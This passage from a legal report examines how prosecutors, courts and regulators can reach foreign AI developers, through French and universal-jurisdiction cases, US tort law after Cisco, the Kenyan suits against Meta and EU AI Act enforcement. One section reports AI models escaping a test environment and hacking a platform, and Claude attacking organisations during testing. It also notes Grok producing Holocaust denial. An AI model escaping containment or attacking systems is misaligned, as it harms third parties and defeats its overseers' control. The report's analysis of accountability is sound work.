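Corporate liability also makes it easier to prosecute when one employee knew about a danger and another made the decision. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 goes furthest in this respect, because no single manager has to be guilty. The prosecutor must prove that the company grossly breached a duty of care, and that the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of the breach. The Act covers foreign companies if the fatal injury happens in the United Kingdom, and the fine has no upper limit. An English prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who is independent of ministers in individual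 cases. Prosecutors would still face the problem of causation in Case 2.

A local subsidiary is a separate legal person from its American parent. A prosecutor who charges only the subsidiary may find that it sold advertising and had no part in releasing the model.

### Telegram, X and Grok

French police arrested Pavel Durov, co-founder of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport on 24 August 2024. Investigating judges then placed him under *formal investigation*, the French step closest to a charge, which requires serious or consistent evidence. The 12 counts concern Telegram's alleged refusal to cooperate with the authorities and its alleged complicity in drug dealing, fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse images through a lack of moderation. Durov had to pay €5 million in bail, report to the police twice a week and stay in France, according to РБК's *Прокурор рассказала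 о продолжении расследования дела Дурова во Франции*. The authorities lifted the travel restrictions in November 2025, but he was still under judicial supervision in spring 2026.

Durov has continued to attend questioning. His fourth session with investigators, in July 2026, lasted more than six hours, according to *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026) in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета. His lawyers said that the investigators still had no evidence to support the accusations. More than two years after the arrest, no trial appears to have been scheduled.

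Durov has been a French citizen since 2021, which gives France an additional link to him. But the judges were able to impose conditions on him mainly because he had flown to Paris. A foreign AI executive who flew to Paris could face similar treatment.

The French investigation into Elon Musk's social network X began on 12 January 2025 with complaints about biased algorithms. Prosecutors later widened it to cover Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) lists the suspected offences, including complicity in distributing sexual images of minors, publishing sexual deepfakes and denying crimes against humanity. Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. Grok later wrote that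 its statement was wrong.

The French case over Grok is probably the closest any prosecutor has come to charging a leading AI developer over what its model produced. Experts told the prosecutors that safeguards could have prevented the abusive images, and a prosecutor in Case 2 would look for the same kind of evidence. But French law already bans the images and Holocaust denial themselves, so the prosecutors do not have to link Grok to someone else's later crime.

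Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026. Prosecutors then summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, which they would have been free to leave at any time. Neither attended. In May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI under formal investigation. If the suspects ignore a formal summons, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

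Musk can therefore slow the case and make it less complete by staying away, but he cannot block it. He has called it politically motivated. In a book due out in September 2026, the head of the Paris cybercrime section, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for judges to charge him, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). The judges do not appear to have charged him by early December.

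### Universal jurisdiction in practice

Universal jurisdiction matters mainly in Case 1, if the territorial state cannot or will not prosecute the company's staff. FIDH's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), published with other human rights groups, covers 91 cases in 20 countries. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) reports 34 new cases that opened or became public in 2025, and 23 convictions that year. These figures include cases based on the nationality of the suspect or victim, so fewer cases rest on universal jurisdiction alone.

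| Country | Link to the suspect | Who can start the case | Can the government stop it? | Trial in absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Habitual residence; presence is enough for torture | The national anti-terrorist prosecutor; victims can also start torture cases | Ministers cannot give orders in individual cases | Yes |
| Germany | None, but the prosecutor can drop a case if the suspect is not in Germany and is unlikely to come | The federal prosecutor | The justice minister can instruct the federal prosecutor | No |
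| Sweden | Some connection to Sweden | A prosecutor with official authorisation | Yes, if the government itself decides on authorisation | Only in narrow circumstances |
| Netherlands | Presence, unless the suspect or victim is Dutch | A prosecutor; victims can ask a court to order a prosecution | The justice minister has traditionally been able to instruct prosecutors | Yes |

France's residence rule would protect an American engineer from prosecution if he came to Paris for a conference, but probably not if he had moved there to work in the company's laboratory. ICRC's *France, Legislative Developments on Universal Jurisdiction* explains that French courts judge residence by how long a person stays and by the person's family, social and professional ties. The prosecutor must also check that no other competent court is seeking the suspect.

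In French torture cases, the suspect has to be in France only when the case opens, as Human Rights Watch noted in 2006. Ely Ould Dah, a Mauritanian officer, was visiting France in 1999 when two human rights groups filed a complaint against him. He escaped to Mauritania in 2000, and a French court convicted him in his absence in 2005.

The residence rule also does not apply if a victim was French. On 3 December 2026 French prosecutors charged a former Syrian general, Bassam al-Hassan, with complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity over chemical attacks in 2013. Lebanon had arrested him the month before and extradited him, according to AFP's *France charges Syria ex-general over chemical weapons use* (2026). The case involves victims with French nationality. If a French aid worker died in one of the strikes in Case 1, France could therefore investigate the company's staff wherever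 they lived, whereas the ICC cannot claim jurisdiction based on a victim's nationality.

Germany has the broadest statute, but its prosecutors have considerable discretion and cannot bring an absent suspect to trial. The Netherlands may be a riskier place for the engineer to change planes, since her presence there would be enough to give Dutch courts jurisdiction.

### Companies that supplied foreign crimes

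European prosecutors have brought several cases against businesspeople over crimes committed by their foreign customers or partners. The table shows where those cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Accusation | Proceedings began | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frans van Anraat, Netherlands | Complicity in genocide and war crimes in Iraq | Arrest in 2004 | Final conviction for war crimes in 2009; 16 years and 6 months in prison |
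| Lundin Oil, Sweden | Complicity in war crimes in Sudan | 2010 | Trial ended in May 2026; judgment due on 17 February 2027 |
| Lafarge, France | Financing terrorism in Syria | 2017 | Convictions in April 2026; all the defendants have appealed |
| Lafarge, France | Complicity in crimes against humanity in Syria | 2017 | Cour de cassation allowed the charge to stand in January 2024 |
| Amesys, France | Complicity in torture in Libya | 2012 | Appeal court upheld the main charges in November 2022; no trial known |
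| Nexa, France | Complicity in torture in Egypt | 2017 | Appeal court cancelled the charges in December 2022 but left the investigation open |

#### Chemicals for Iraq

Van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that can also be used to make mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's forces used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. The Dutch courts acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds, but they convicted him of complicity in war crimes. According to the abstract of *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, the appeal judges found he knew that Iraq could and would use the resulting weapons against its enemies.

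Van Anraat's sentence was 15 years at trial and 17 on appeal. The Supreme Court cut six months because the proceedings had taken so long (International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*). The court also relied on the fact that he had remained Iraq's only supplier of the chemical after the 1988 attack on Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people (JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010)). This supports the idea that updates sent after notice of unlawful attacks carry the most legal risk for the staff in Case 1. However, van Anraat was Dutch and had returned to live in the Netherlands, so prosecutors had no trouble getting him to court.

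#### Oil in Sudan

The Lundin case tests how far this reasoning extends to executives who supplied no weapon. Ian Lundin, who is Swedish, and Alex Schneiter, who is Swiss, are accused of asking Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security around an oil field. Prosecutors say that the army and an allied militia bombed civilians and burned villages to take control of the area. They want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter (Africanews, *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*, 2026). Both men deny the charges and say the company had no such relationship with the government. At the start of the trial, prosecutors also sought to fine the company 3 million kronor and confiscate 1.4 billion kronor, about $127 million (TRT World, *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'*).

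Schneiter was in Switzerland when Swedish prosecutors charged him, and he argued that Sweden had no jurisdiction. The Swedish Supreme Court ruled against him in 2022. According to the judgment, the Swedish government had authorised the prosecution. The court required some connection to Sweden and found enough of one in his case, where the alleged crime concerned the business of a Swedish oil group (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Swedish court has jurisdiction to hear a case of alleged war crimes*). An American engineer whose employer had only a sales office in Stockholm would have a stronger argument against jurisdiction.

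The trial was the longest in Swedish history, with hearings from September 2023 to May 2026. The judges had planned to rule on 3 December 2026 but need more time to write the judgment, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). By the time they rule, the alleged crimes will be at least 23 years old.

#### Payments in Syria

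Lafarge paid armed groups, including Islamic State, about €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014 to keep a cement plant running in northern Syria. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company and eight individuals of financing terrorism. Keystone-SDA's *Lafarge appeals against terrorism financing verdict* (2026) reports that the court described the arrangement as in effect a "business partnership" with Islamic State. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, was sentenced to six years and went to prison straight from the courtroom. One of the other convicted men, a Syrian intermediary, is still at large (Taştan Sevinç, *Francuska cementna kompanija Lafarge žalit će se na presudu za finansiranje terorizma*, 2026).

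Lafarge was fined €1.125 million, the maximum for the offence, and shares a €4.57 million customs fine with four former executives. These are small sums for a multinational. In 2022 the company had pleaded guilty in the United States over the same payments and agreed to pay about $778 million.

The separate investigation into crimes against humanity matters more for Case 1. In 2021 the Cour de cassation held that an accomplice does not have to share the perpetrators' aims, as long as she helps them knowing that they are committing or will commit such crimes. Knowledge is easier to prove than the purpose that the ICC requires for aiding a crime. If a French court had jurisdiction over the engineer who turned off the warnings about children, it would be no defence that she was only doing her job.

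#### Surveillance technology

The cases against Amesys and Nexa are the closest to a case against an AI developer because both companies sold systems for monitoring communications. Human rights groups complained about Amesys in 2011, and an investigating judge opened a case although the Paris prosecutor opposed it. In the summer of 2021, judges charged Amesys and four executives with complicity in torture for supplying surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya between 2007 and 2011 (FIDH). In November 2022, the Paris appeal court upheld the charges against the company and its executives but cancelled those against two employees (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

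The following month the same court cancelled the charges against Nexa's managers over a sale to Egypt but left the case open, so the investigating judges could continue (VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped*). Nexa Technologies (2024) says the charges were cancelled because its product extracted only metadata, not the content of messages, and because French export control had not blocked the sale. Passing an export check does not give a company immunity, but it makes it harder to prove that its managers knew they were assisting torture. The staff in Case 1 would probably rely on American export approval in the same way.

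### Selective prosecutions, diplomatic pressure and fair notice

Critics say European courts use universal jurisdiction against people from weak states. Roger Lumbala, a former Congolese rebel leader, accused a Paris court of colonialism and refused to attend his trial, which went ahead with nobody on the defence bench (*Universal Jurisdiction as Justice*). The court sentenced him to 30 years in December 2025. By contrast, the German federal prosecutor rejected complaints in 2005 and 2007 against Donald Rumsfeld, US defence secretary until 2006, over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

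The criticism is largely fair, and TRIAL International itself accepts that power affects which cases go ahead. But it does not show that Lumbala was innocent, and dropping the cases that prosecutors can win would not help victims elsewhere. The corporate cases are less open to the charge of colonialism because European courts are mostly judging European companies. That also limits their value as precedents, since none of them shows that a European government would let its prosecutors put the staff of a large American or Chinese developer on trial.

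Governments have weakened universal jurisdiction laws under foreign pressure before. Belgium once had one of the broadest, and in 2003 complainants used it against former US President George H. W. Bush and American commanders. US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels, and Belgium replaced the law within months. In 2013 Spanish judges ordered the arrest of China's former president, Jiang Zemin, over alleged crimes in Tibet. China protested, and Spain's parliament narrowed its law the following March.

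Giving the home state the first chance to prosecute could reduce this friction. In a 2002 ICJ case, three judges accepted that a state could start universal jurisdiction proceedings against an absent suspect, but only if it first offered the case to the suspect's own government and an independent prosecutor brought the charges. Other judges thought that the suspect had to be present. Ordinary territorial charges should cause less legal argument, since the United States also prosecutes foreigners for crimes that affect it, but the dispute over X suggests that the political argument may be just as fierce.

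Another concern is fair notice. People should be able to tell in advance what the criminal law forbids, and a developer whose model is available worldwide might have to consider nearly 200 legal systems. Van Anraat complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the definition of war crimes was too vague. The court rejected his argument in 2010 because using mustard gas was clearly criminal when he sold the chemical. The Dutch appeal court had already warned that careless traders "can become involved in most serious criminal offences" (Disarmament Insight, *War crimes*, 2009). The staff in Case 1 could hardly claim they didn't know that deliberately bombing families is a crime.

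The objection is stronger in Case 2. Manslaughter is an old offence, but no court has decided how much care a developer must take before releasing a general-purpose model, and experts disagree about which test results should stop a release. A junior researcher could reasonably say that nobody had told her how much care was required. The managers would find that harder to say if they had overridden their company's own written rule against releasing the model.

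## Suing developers and fining them through regulators

Victims can sue a developer without waiting for a prosecution or an arrest. In an American or English civil court, they only have to show that their account is more likely true than not, and they can claim money from the company itself. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anybody is hurt.

The United States is the obvious place to sue an American developer, because the company keeps most of its money and records there. American judges can also order the company to hand over internal messages before trial, which the ICC cannot do.

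### The Alien Tort Statute

For about 40 years, foreigners who accused American companies of helping with atrocities abroad relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. The statute lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for damages over a *tort*, or civil wrong, that violates international law. Congress passed it after an assault on a French diplomat in Philadelphia caused the new country diplomatic trouble. Lawyers hardly used it until 1980, when an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a Paraguayan policeman over the torture and death of their son.

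The statute says which courts may hear such claims, but not which wrongs a person may sue for. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said judges could fill this gap in rare cases. A claimant had to rely on a clearly defined rule that nations generally accept, and the judges had to think it wise to allow the claim even though Congress had not authorized it.

The Court then ruled out most of the cases that might have qualified. In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians accused oil companies in the Shell group of helping Nigerian forces attack protesters. The Court held that the statute does not cover violations outside the United States. In *Jesner* (2018), a suit against Jordan's Arab Bank over attacks in Israel, it barred claims against foreign corporations. In *Nestlé* (2021), Malians said traffickers had forced them as children to work on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The Court held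 that general business decisions made at an American head office do not connect a foreign abuse closely enough to the United States.

After these rulings, plaintiffs could still argue that an American company was liable for help it had given from the United States, and the staff in Case 1 give their help from there.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China banned in 1999, made that argument against Cisco Systems, a maker of network equipment in San Jose, California. They alleged that Cisco had designed much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese authorities used to find, arrest and torture believers. According to their complaint, Cisco promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in San Jose kept upgrading it. AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun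 Gong* reports that Cisco called the allegations unfounded and offensive. The allegations never went to trial. The believers sued in 2011, a judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023.

The Supreme Court ended the suit on 23 June 2026. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), six of the nine justices held that courts may not create any new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress has the power to create a right to sue, and that such cases always affect foreign policy, since even a suit against an American company usually requires judges to decide whether a foreign government committed atrocities. She added that if nobody can sue for the main violation, nobody can sue for helping with it.

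One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the Act does not allow claims against people who only assist the torturer.

Victims of technology sold to foreign governments have very few claims left, and the families in Case 1 and Case 2 could use none of them. The Court left alone its earlier assumption that foreigners can sue over piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conducts, three wrongs that eighteenth-century lawyers recognised. The 1991 Act still covers torturers and people who order torture, but not companies. Congress has also allowed claims for aiding terrorism, but only by US nationals and only where a designated terrorist group was behind the attack.

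Claimants have also lost bargaining power, because a company has little reason to settle a claim that a judge must dismiss. Few claimants ever won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute, but Barrett acknowledges in the opinion that many obtained large settlements.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation at the Rome conference and had joined a brief supporting the believers, criticised the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). The majority's argument about Congress is serious, but it concerns who may create a right to sue, not whether what Cisco allegedly did was lawful. Congress could reverse the result with a short statute, but that looks unlikely soon, since the Trump administration took Cisco's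 side.

### Ordinary negligence claims

The *Cisco* ruling does not affect ordinary tort law, which comes mostly from US states and does not depend on international law. Villagers from Aceh, Indonesia, sued ExxonMobil in 2001 over killings and torture by soldiers who guarded its gas plant. Their ordinary tort claims outlasted those under the Alien Tort Statute, and the company settled in May 2023, shortly before trial.

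To win a negligence claim, the families in Case 2 would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the deaths, and that the deaths caused them a loss that the law compensates. The managers' decision to override the company's safety findings would greatly help the families prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

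The company would argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. On this point, American law is more favourable to the families than English criminal law would be to a prosecutor. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary that many American judges follow, a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it risked that kind of crime. If the safety findings warned that the model could help somebody carry out a mass killing, the attack was the danger that made the release negligent.

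Duty is harder to establish, because a judge might hesitate to say that a developer owes a duty of care to everyone in the world whom a user might harm. American courts have begun to let negligence and product liability claims over chatbots go ahead, as a federal judge in Florida did in May 2025 in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. But that teenager was a customer, and the 400 victims in Case 2 probably never used the model.

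The suit in Case 1 could also fail because American judges avoid questions that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In 2007 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Caterpillar over bulldozers that the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so the judges thought that ruling against Caterpillar would mean ruling on American foreign policy. The families in Case 1 would probably lose for the same reason if American military aid had paid for the targeting system, but they would have a better chance if the army had bought it with its own money.

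#### When the judge sends the case abroad

Even a sound claim may fail because of *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case if a court in another country is available and clearly more suitable. The judge considers where the witnesses and evidence are, which country's law applies and which public has the greater interest in the outcome.

The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), arose from a plane crash in Scotland that killed six Scots. American companies had made the aircraft and its propeller, and the families sued in the United States because American law was more generous. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their suit. It held that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's, and that less generous law abroad is not normally a reason to keep a case in the United States.

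Judges often attach conditions to such a dismissal. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1986 a New York judge dismissed the claims against Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, so that they could be heard in India, on the condition that the company accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction. Union Carbide settled there in 1989 for $470 million, far less than India had claimed.

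The families in Case 2 would have a better argument for staying in California than the Scottish families had for staying in Pennsylvania. The deaths and the police evidence are abroad, but the decision to release the model was made in California, and the records that explain it are there. If the families lost that argument, they should at least ask for conditions like those in the Bhopal case. After telling an American judge that Kenya is the right place for the trial, the company would find it hard to tell a Kenyan judge that it isn't.

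Claimants can sue a Chinese developer in China, where courts have jurisdiction over companies based there. Since January 2024, however, China's civil procedure law has allowed those courts to dismiss some cases that a foreign court is better placed to hear. A suit over a system that the Chinese government had approved or bought would be very unlikely to succeed.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

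Victims can also sue where the harm happened, even if the company says it has no presence there. Three groups have sued Meta, the American owner of Facebook, in Nairobi, although Meta maintains that it has no employees in Kenya and does no business there (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*).

Two of the suits come from content moderators who reviewed violent and abusive Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a Meta contractor. Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued in May 2022 over pay, mental health support and the treatment of workers who tried to form a union. More than 180 others sued in March 2023, after Meta decided to close the moderation centre. They say Meta told its next contractor not to hire them.

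The third suit concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region between 2020 and 2022. A Facebook post accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of links with the rebels. Three weeks later, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in December 2022 with an Amnesty International legal adviser and a Kenyan rights group. They argue that Meta's algorithms spread hatred and that the company employed too few moderators who understood the languages and the conflict. They want Meta to change its algorithms, hire more of these moderators and pay into a fund for victims.

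#### How the courts dealt with jurisdiction

Meta had no known address in Kenya, so the claimants needed a judge's permission to deliver the court papers abroad. The claimants in the Ethiopian case got permission in April 2023, but Motaung did not get it until January 2024, after long procedural arguments.

Meta also asked the courts to strike out the claims. The moderators answered that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital services tax. They relied on an Australian ruling that an American video game company did business in Australia through its online customers. They also pointed out that the alleged violations took place in Nairobi, where foreign moderators had been brought to work.

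In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal refused to strike out either of the moderators' suits. The judges held that only a full trial could settle several disputed facts, including whether Meta does business in Kenya over the internet and whether it employed the moderators. They did not find that Kenya has jurisdiction over Meta, although news reports often describe the ruling that way. A lower court had already called Meta the moderators' "true employer", according to Nothias, but the appeal judges treated that question as open.

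The Ethiopian case had a weaker link to Kenya, since the professor lived and died in Ethiopia. Meta also argued that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to American courts. The petitioners replied that they were complaining about violations of their rights, not a breach of contract. In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Kenya's High Court let the case proceed because moderators in Kenya may have made, or failed to make, decisions that affected people elsewhere. It did so even though Sama had stopped moderating for Meta in March 2023, three months after the petition. The judge sent the case to a bench of at least three judges, who will consider, among other questions, how far Kenyan jurisdiction extends over digital decisions that cause harm in another country. Meta could still win on this point.

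#### Where the cases stand

More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether Meta did anything wrong. In the moderators' cases, mediation failed in 2023, and the employment court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. The court later ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, according to allAfrica. The larger case returned to the court on 19 October, but the court had still made no findings on the claims (Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026)). In the Ethiopian case, the High Court listed a hearing for 12 November on whether the petitioners may add new evidence.

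The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Kenya also has jobs to lose. Sama announced those 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended another contract in Nairobi. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

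AI developers also hire contractors in Kenya, often to label training data. Their presence there would help a claimant less than the moderators' presence helped the Ethiopian petitioners, because labelling data has little to do with a decision to release a dangerous model. The families in Case 2 would not need a local link of this kind if the victims had died in Kenya, since courts in most countries accept claims over injuries on their own territory. Meta's argument about terms of service would also be weak against the families, because the victims did not accept the developer's terms, though the attacker may have.

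European law will soon make such claims easier. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for death or injury caused by defective software, including AI systems, even if they were not careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against its importer or authorised representative instead. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

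### Rules as a condition of sale

A government that cannot regulate a foreign company's laboratory can still set conditions for selling in its own market. Countries have long done this with cars, medicines and food. The EU's AI Act does the same for AI, and according to the law firm Cooley (2026), it applies worldwide to companies that place AI on the EU market.

The Act covers a provider that supplies an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based and even if it charges nothing. A *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The Act also covers foreign providers and users of an AI system if the system's output is used in the EU. An American company that used AI on servers in Virginia to screen job applicants for a German employer would therefore have to comply.

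The Act has two large exceptions. It does not apply to systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which rules it out in Case 1. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, which limits its use in Case 3.

#### The authorised representative

Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an *authorised representative* inside it before supplying a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If it thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the European Commission why. Providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of very large-scale harm.

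The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe, which would have saved the Kenyan claimants months of argument. But the Commission has little to collect from the representative, which may be a small firm, and fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models fall on the provider.

#### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test a model and require changes. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高, 2026).

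Amendments known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, widened the office's role. It is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. The office also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point.

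The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Some concerned the security and outside testing of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August.

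The first formal proceedings may follow soon. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only asked both companies for information.

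It is disputed whether the Act's exemption for research covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think that the Act covers only models already on the market. The official's reading makes practical sense, because an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one. But it is hard to reconcile with the text, which exempts testing and has no provision ending the exemption if the test goes wrong.

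### How large the fines can be

The Act caps fines for large companies at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the cap for providers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3 per cent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same figures for breaches of the transparency rules, such as failing to label deepfakes.

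Banned practices carry the highest fines. The newest ban began on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Breaking it can lead to a fine of €35 million or 7 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

If a provider with a yearly turnover of €40 billion fails to assess the risks of its most advanced model, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion, because that is more than €15 million. The table shows the other maximum fines for the same company.

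| Breach | Ceiling | Turnover above which the percentage applies | Ceiling for this provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €500 million | €2.8 billion |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including misleading answers to the Commission | €15 million or 3% | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| Transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| Misleading answers to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €750 million | €400 million |

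Actual fines will probably be much lower, at least at first. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel the fine.

In Case 2, the Commission could fine the developer without proving that the model caused the 400 deaths. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and managers who overrode their own safety findings may have broken this duty on the day of the release. A fine of €1.2 billion would equal €3 million for each person killed, but the families would receive none of it, because fines go to the public budget. They would still need to sue for compensation, and the Commission's findings could help them prove carelessness.

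### The home state's complaint

The US government objects that foreign rules govern American companies without American consent. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta's lawyers made a similar argument to the Court of Appeal in Nairobi, saying that imposing Kenyan law on foreign companies violated the sovereignty of the companies' own countries.

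The usual reply is that companies choose to sell in Europe and accept its rules when they do, just as European carmakers accept American crash standards. The AI Act also applies to European developers such as Mistral. Both home states, the United States and China, regulate foreign technology in the same way. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover foreign services offered to the Chinese public.

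This reply is convincing for products sold in Europe and for work done in Nairobi, but weaker when a regulator or court acts on conduct that has little to do with a local sale. If the Commission fined OpenAI over a test that went wrong in the United States, the company could fairly say that it had not yet offered the model to anyone in Europe. Meta has a similar point in the Ethiopian case, where the killing took place in one foreign country and engineers designed the algorithm in another.

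Training a separate model for Europe is expensive, so a developer may follow European rules everywhere, and Americans may then get a product shaped by legislators they did not elect. This complaint has some force, but following European rules everywhere is the company's commercial choice, and it could offer Europeans a more limited version instead.

### What these routes reach, and how companies avoid them

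| Route | Case 1: targeting system | Case 2: released model | Case 3: banned training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute | Closed since *Cisco* | Closed | Closed |
| Negligence suit in the United States | Difficult, especially if American aid paid for the system | The best claim in the home state, if the judge does not send it abroad | No claim, because nobody has suffered harm |
| Suit where the harm happened | Possible, but the evidence is mostly in the United States | Strong on jurisdiction; causation is still disputed | No claim |
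| EU AI Act | Does not apply to purely military systems | Applies if the company supplied the model in the EU | Does not cover training alone, but can keep a banned system off the EU market if EU law also bans it |

The Act may give some early warning in Case 3. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends. The requirement helps only if the provider plans to supply the model in Europe.

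A company can avoid the Act by leaving the EU market, though that is expensive. If the provider with €40 billion in turnover earned a quarter of it in the EU, it would give up €10 billion a year to avoid a fine of at most €1.2 billion for each breach of the model rules. Leaving would make more sense for a company that had few European customers or could not comply without abandoning its main product. Leaving would not cancel liability for earlier breaches, just as closing the Nairobi moderation centre has not ended the cases against Meta.

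A developer that releases a model's weights from outside the EU has probably still supplied the model there if Europeans can freely download them. Some developers therefore exclude Europe in the licence, as Meta did in 2024 for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a clear exclusion can shift the provider's duties to whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market. But a licence will not stop an attacker from downloading the model, and an order to withdraw the model will not remove the copies people already have.

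A developer's simplest protection against a judgment or fine is to keep no assets in the country that issues it. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has left several European fines unpaid. A Kenyan court could order a developer to compensate all 400 families in Case 2, but if the developer had no assets in Kenya, the families would have to ask a court in another country to make it pay.

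## Enforcing one country's decision in another

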